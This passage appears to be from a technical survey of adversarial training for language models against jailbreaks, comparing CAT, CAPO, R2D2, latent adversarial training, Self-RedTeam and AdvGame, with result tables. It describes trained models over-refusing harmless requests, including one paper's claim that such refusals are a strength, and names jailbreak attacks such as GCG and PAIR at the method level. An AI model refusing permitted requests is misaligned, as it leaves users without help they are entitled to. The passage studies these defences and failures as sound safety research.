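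1. Draw a batch with seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.
2. For each harmful request, search for the δ that makes the harmful reply most probable.
3. Hold δ fixed and compute the toward and away terms. The safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
4. Add the loss on the ordinary requests, which the adversary leaves alone, and update the weights. Xhonneux and colleagues set a and b to 0.5 and c to 1.

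### Refusing everything

Without the usefulness term, the best solution is to refuse every request. The toward term is then zero, its lowest possible value, and every harmful reply has probability zero. No attack can change this, because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

For an image classifier, a constant output has a loss of ln K and is optimal only when the adversary is strong enough. The language model's harmful examples all have the same correct reply, so on them a constant refusal is optimal whatever the adversary's budget, even zero. Only the ordinary requests train the model to distinguish between prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the HarmBench group found the usefulness term necessary for this reason. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another training defence that also includes such a term, to prevent indiscriminate refusal.

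The usefulness term rules out refusing everything, but a model can still refuse every request of a certain kind. If the harmful training requests are all short commands and few of the ordinary ones are, a model can do well by refusing short commands. The R2D2 model behaved much like this, refusing "Tell me a story" but answering "Could you please tell me a story?"

### Limits on the away term

The away term can also damage a model because ln p has no lower limit. Suppose training has already reduced the probability of a harmful reply to 1%. Reducing it to 0.01% makes little practical difference, but it lowers ln p from −4.6 to −9.2. With a weight of 0.5, that drop would improve the training objective by 2.3, enough to offset a change that made every useful answer ten times less likely.

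The gradient also does not fade as p approaches zero, because the slope of ln p with respect to the reply's score is 1 − p, which approaches 1. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) studied this problem in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget certain data. When the paper's experiments used only a term like ln p, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero. The quality of the forgetting improved briefly and then fell too. The paper calls this catastrophic collapse.

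One remedy is a cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues saw models with an extreme away term stop answering harmless requests, so they almost flatten each term once it falls to a chosen value c:

- if L is above c, use L
- otherwise, use 0.999c + 0.001L

(The paper's printed formula has the inequality reversed, but its description matches this version.) For the away term, c is usually −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. Below that, the incentive to reduce the probability further is a thousand times weaker. The toward term has a cut-off of 0.5, so the model gains little from making its refusals more certain than about 61%.

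Another remedy is a loss with a lower limit. R2D2 replaces ln p with −ln(1 − p), which is never below zero and whose slope with respect to the score is p, so the push fades as the harmful reply becomes unlikely. The loss from *Negative Preference Optimization*, as given in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), can be written as

(2/β) ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. With β = 1, the slope with respect to ln p is 1 at the start and 0.02 once p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀.

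A bounded loss isn't always better. Xhonneux and colleagues tried −ln(1 − p) and could not find settings that gave a model both robustness and some usefulness, possibly because a long reply has a tiny probability even when the model is likely to write it. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of 0.003%, and the loss's slope is almost zero unless the loss treats each token separately.

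Xhonneux and colleagues also propose CAPO, which needs no ordinary requests. Let d be the increase in ln p(s) since the start of training minus the increase in ln p(h), with the adversary acting only on the new model. CAPO minimises

(d − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.25 the target for d is 2, so the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should rise about 7.4-fold and no further. As β approaches zero, the target grows without limit. In runs on a small model, lowering β towards zero reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 38% to about 25%, which is chance. Changing the budget had a similar effect. The most robust model in that comparison scored zero, which is below chance and suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers.

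### Results of continuous attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three attacks. GCG produces unreadable strings, and AutoDAN and PAIR produce readable prompts. To measure over-refusal, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10, and the other figures are percentages. Lower figures are better for the three attacks.

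| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 60.3 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 61.7 | 5.74 |
| Zephyr, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 56.7 | 5.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 | 6.74 |
| Mistral, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 | 8.14 |
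| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 | 7.53 |

(The original table labels the Zephyr CAT model as CAPO, and the text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% instead of 60%.)

R2D2 blocked the attack it had trained on, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests, and the PAIR attack still often worked. Its MMLU score doesn't reflect these problems and is higher than the original model's. Xhonneux and colleagues trace this to a flaw in the usual tests. Chat models take input in a template whose markers separate the user's words from the model's. Researchers had used the template for safety tests but not for tests like MMLU, so a model could refuse in one setting and answer in the other. With the template, the original model refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, while R2D2 refused 308. The Zephyr model trained with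 CAT refused 217, although it had answered almost all the harmless requests.

CAT's results vary a lot between models. It gave little protection against PAIR on Mistral and none on Phi-3-mini, where it also caused over-refusal. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini. Each test used only 40 requests, so a single request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) move the attack deeper into the network. They reason that later layers represent more abstract features, so attacks there should expose harmful behaviour more directly. Their adversary alters the activations (the numbers passed between layers) at four layers, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt positions. Its goal is to make the harmful reply likely and the safe one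 unlikely. The model is trained towards the opposite goal, with the bounded term −ln(1 − p) pushing it away from the harmful reply. For Llama-3-8B, a third term penalises any change in the model's predictions on ordinary requests.

On that model, combining this training with embedding attacks cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. With refusal training but no adversary, GCG's rate fell to 3.9%, but PAIR's was 14.3%. The combined training lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

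Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later got very different results when they applied latent adversarial training to Llama-3.1-8B in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied image classifiers.) They tested the model on XSTest, which includes 250 short, harmless requests containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Linux process. The original model answered 92.4% of these requests, and the retrained model answered only one (0.4%). On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 94.8% to 55.2%.

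The two groups used different models and probably different settings, so the new result does not refute the old one. The original test also counted replies as refusals only if they contained certain phrases, so it could have missed other unhelpful replies. But the new result shows that the method can come very close to the degenerate solution on one kind of prompt, even with a bounded loss and a term to preserve usefulness.

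### One model as attacker and defender

The same paper proposes Self-RedTeam, which replaces the numerical attack with a language model that writes prompts. A single model plays both roles and learns by reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely:

1. Give the model a harmful or harmless request and ask it, as attacker, to rewrite the request without changing its intent. A harmless request should come out looking suspicious.
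2. Give the result to the same model as defender. Each role can reason privately before it answers.
3. Use a separate classifier to judge whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Reward the defender for safe replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. Give the attacker the opposite reward, plus a bonus for keeping the original intent.

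The harmless prompts keep the defender from getting the highest reward by refusing everything. Suppose the defender earns A for a safe reply and B for a correct decision to refuse or answer, and loses the same amounts otherwise. Always refusing earns A + B on harmful prompts and A − B on harmless ones, an average of A if the two are equally common. A defender that refuses only the harmful prompts and safely answers the rest averages A + B. If every prompt were harmful, both strategies would earn A + B.

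Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified game, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. Their proof compares the defender with one that always refuses, which they assume is safe. The guarantee therefore does not cover usefulness, and a model that refuses everything would satisfy it.

The private reasoning made a large difference to over-refusal. The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B. WildJailbreak contains elaborate jailbreaks and harmless prompts written to look like them. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model. All figures are percentages.

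| Training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5 | 98.4 | 92.4 | 24.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8 | 82.4 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4 | 52.8 | 98.5 | 23.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 21.4 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 21.4 |

(Self-RedTeam also trains on the original model's answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its conversational ability.)

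The two models that refuse too much do so on different kinds of prompt. The model from latent adversarial training, which used plain harmful requests, refuses plain harmless ones. The model from self-play, which used elaborate rewritten prompts, refuses almost half of the elaborate harmless ones without private reasoning. Each model seems to have learned partly to refuse the format of its training attacks. A test that used only one format would have missed one of these failures.

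### Separate attackers and defenders

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write attacks when asked to is itself unsafe. They also object to giving the attacker the exact opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a proper refusal.

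In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request if the defender complies, and on a harmless one if the defender declines. The attacker therefore looks for prompts that make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Robey and colleagues made a similar change for image classifiers by having the adversary aim for errors instead of a high loss. In AdvGame, a judge model compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each separately, and versions of the attacker and defender that use running averages of their weights generate the training text.

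Paulus and colleagues compared the methods on the same tests. The two attack columns give success rates on fixed sets of jailbreaks, so lower is better. Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult requests. The judges differ from those in the previous table, so the scores in the two tables can't be compared.

| Model | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
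|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 71.9 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 58.6 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 69.9 | 88.0 | 69.1 | 41.0 |

The Qwen result is one of the best so far. Robustness rose greatly, while compliance fell by less than six points and general ability did not decline. Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight, but on Llama it was 29 points for harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. This loss does not show up in the XSTest and MMLU scores. Self-RedTeam lost 26 points on the same prompts here but only five in its creators' own test, so the size of the loss depends a lot on how a group trains and judges the model.

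AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that adapts to the defended model, from 45.0% to 7.2% on Qwen. GCG, another adaptive attack, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. AdvGame's attacker generates only readable text, so the defender never trained on unreadable strings like GCG's.

The attacker's strength mattered less than some other parts of the method. With the full method of Paulus and colleagues, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. The rate rose to 16.6% when they didn't train the attacker to find better jailbreaks, 30.8% when the judge scored replies one at a time, and 49.5% when they left out the running averages.

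Two papers from 2026 report more over-refusal. *CHASE* (2026), which also trains a defender against a learned attacker, reports that its model answered only 24% of the harmless XSTest prompts that use figurative language and refused most of those involving games or stories. The paper argues that these refusals are a strength because jailbreaks often use fictional settings. That doesn't explain the refusals of figurative language, and users with harmless questions still get no answer.

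*PIPETTE* (2026) studies attacks hidden in the data that agents (models that use tools) read. An agent based on Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before adversarial training, 54.6% after reinforcement learning against one set of attacks, and 49.5% after supervised training on the same attacks. For a Llama agent, the figures were 40.2%, 29.9% and 15.5%. These tasks contained no attack and nothing that resembled one, so the drops reflect lost ability more than over-refusal. The paper also found that training on more successful attacks did not guarantee a more robust agent, probably because the attacks covered too few distinct strategies.

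### Measures of over-refusal

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) averages safety and over-refusal into a single score, where lower is better. If both are failure rates, a model that refuses every request scores 50%, and so does one that answers every request. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative because it distinguishes these models.

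Frequent refusal isn't a sign of robustness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. The comparison shows that a low rate of harmful replies doesn't require a high rate of refusing harmless requests, though it can't show what happens when one model receives more adversarial training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a model should reason through the unsafe meanings of an ambiguous request without letting them decide its answer.

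### What carries over from image classifiers

Mixing clean data into adversarial training also works well for language models, and it matters more for them than for image classifiers. A classifier can learn from altered images alone because the images have different labels, but a language model also needs ordinary requests in its training data or a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The harmless examples also have to resemble the attacks, or the model can learn to refuse requests based on their format.

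Bounded losses, which limit the penalty for confident errors in image classifiers, also carry over to language models, where they instead limit the reward for making a harmful reply ever less likely.

It's less clear that budget schedules would help. They help an image classifier leave a starting point where its output is almost constant, but a chat model can already answer requests before adversarial training begins. CAT keeps its budget fixed. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame the attacker improves along with the defender, which has some of the effect of a schedule, although neither paper tests that effect separately.

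For images, a perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel usually leaves an object recognisable, so the original label still applies. Text has no comparable limit, since replacing "a Linux process" with "a person" changes which reply is correct, while a long jailbreak may change almost every word of a request and keep its intent. Limiting changes to the embeddings doesn't solve this. The embeddings of different tokens usually lie much further apart than 5% of their length, so even perfect robustness within that distance would not guarantee robustness to a real change of wording.

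Self-RedTeam and AdvGame replace the perturbation budget with a judge that decides whether a rewritten prompt keeps the original intent. The judge must therefore recognise harmful intent behind misleading wording, which is also what the defender has to learn. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the same circularity arises for images.
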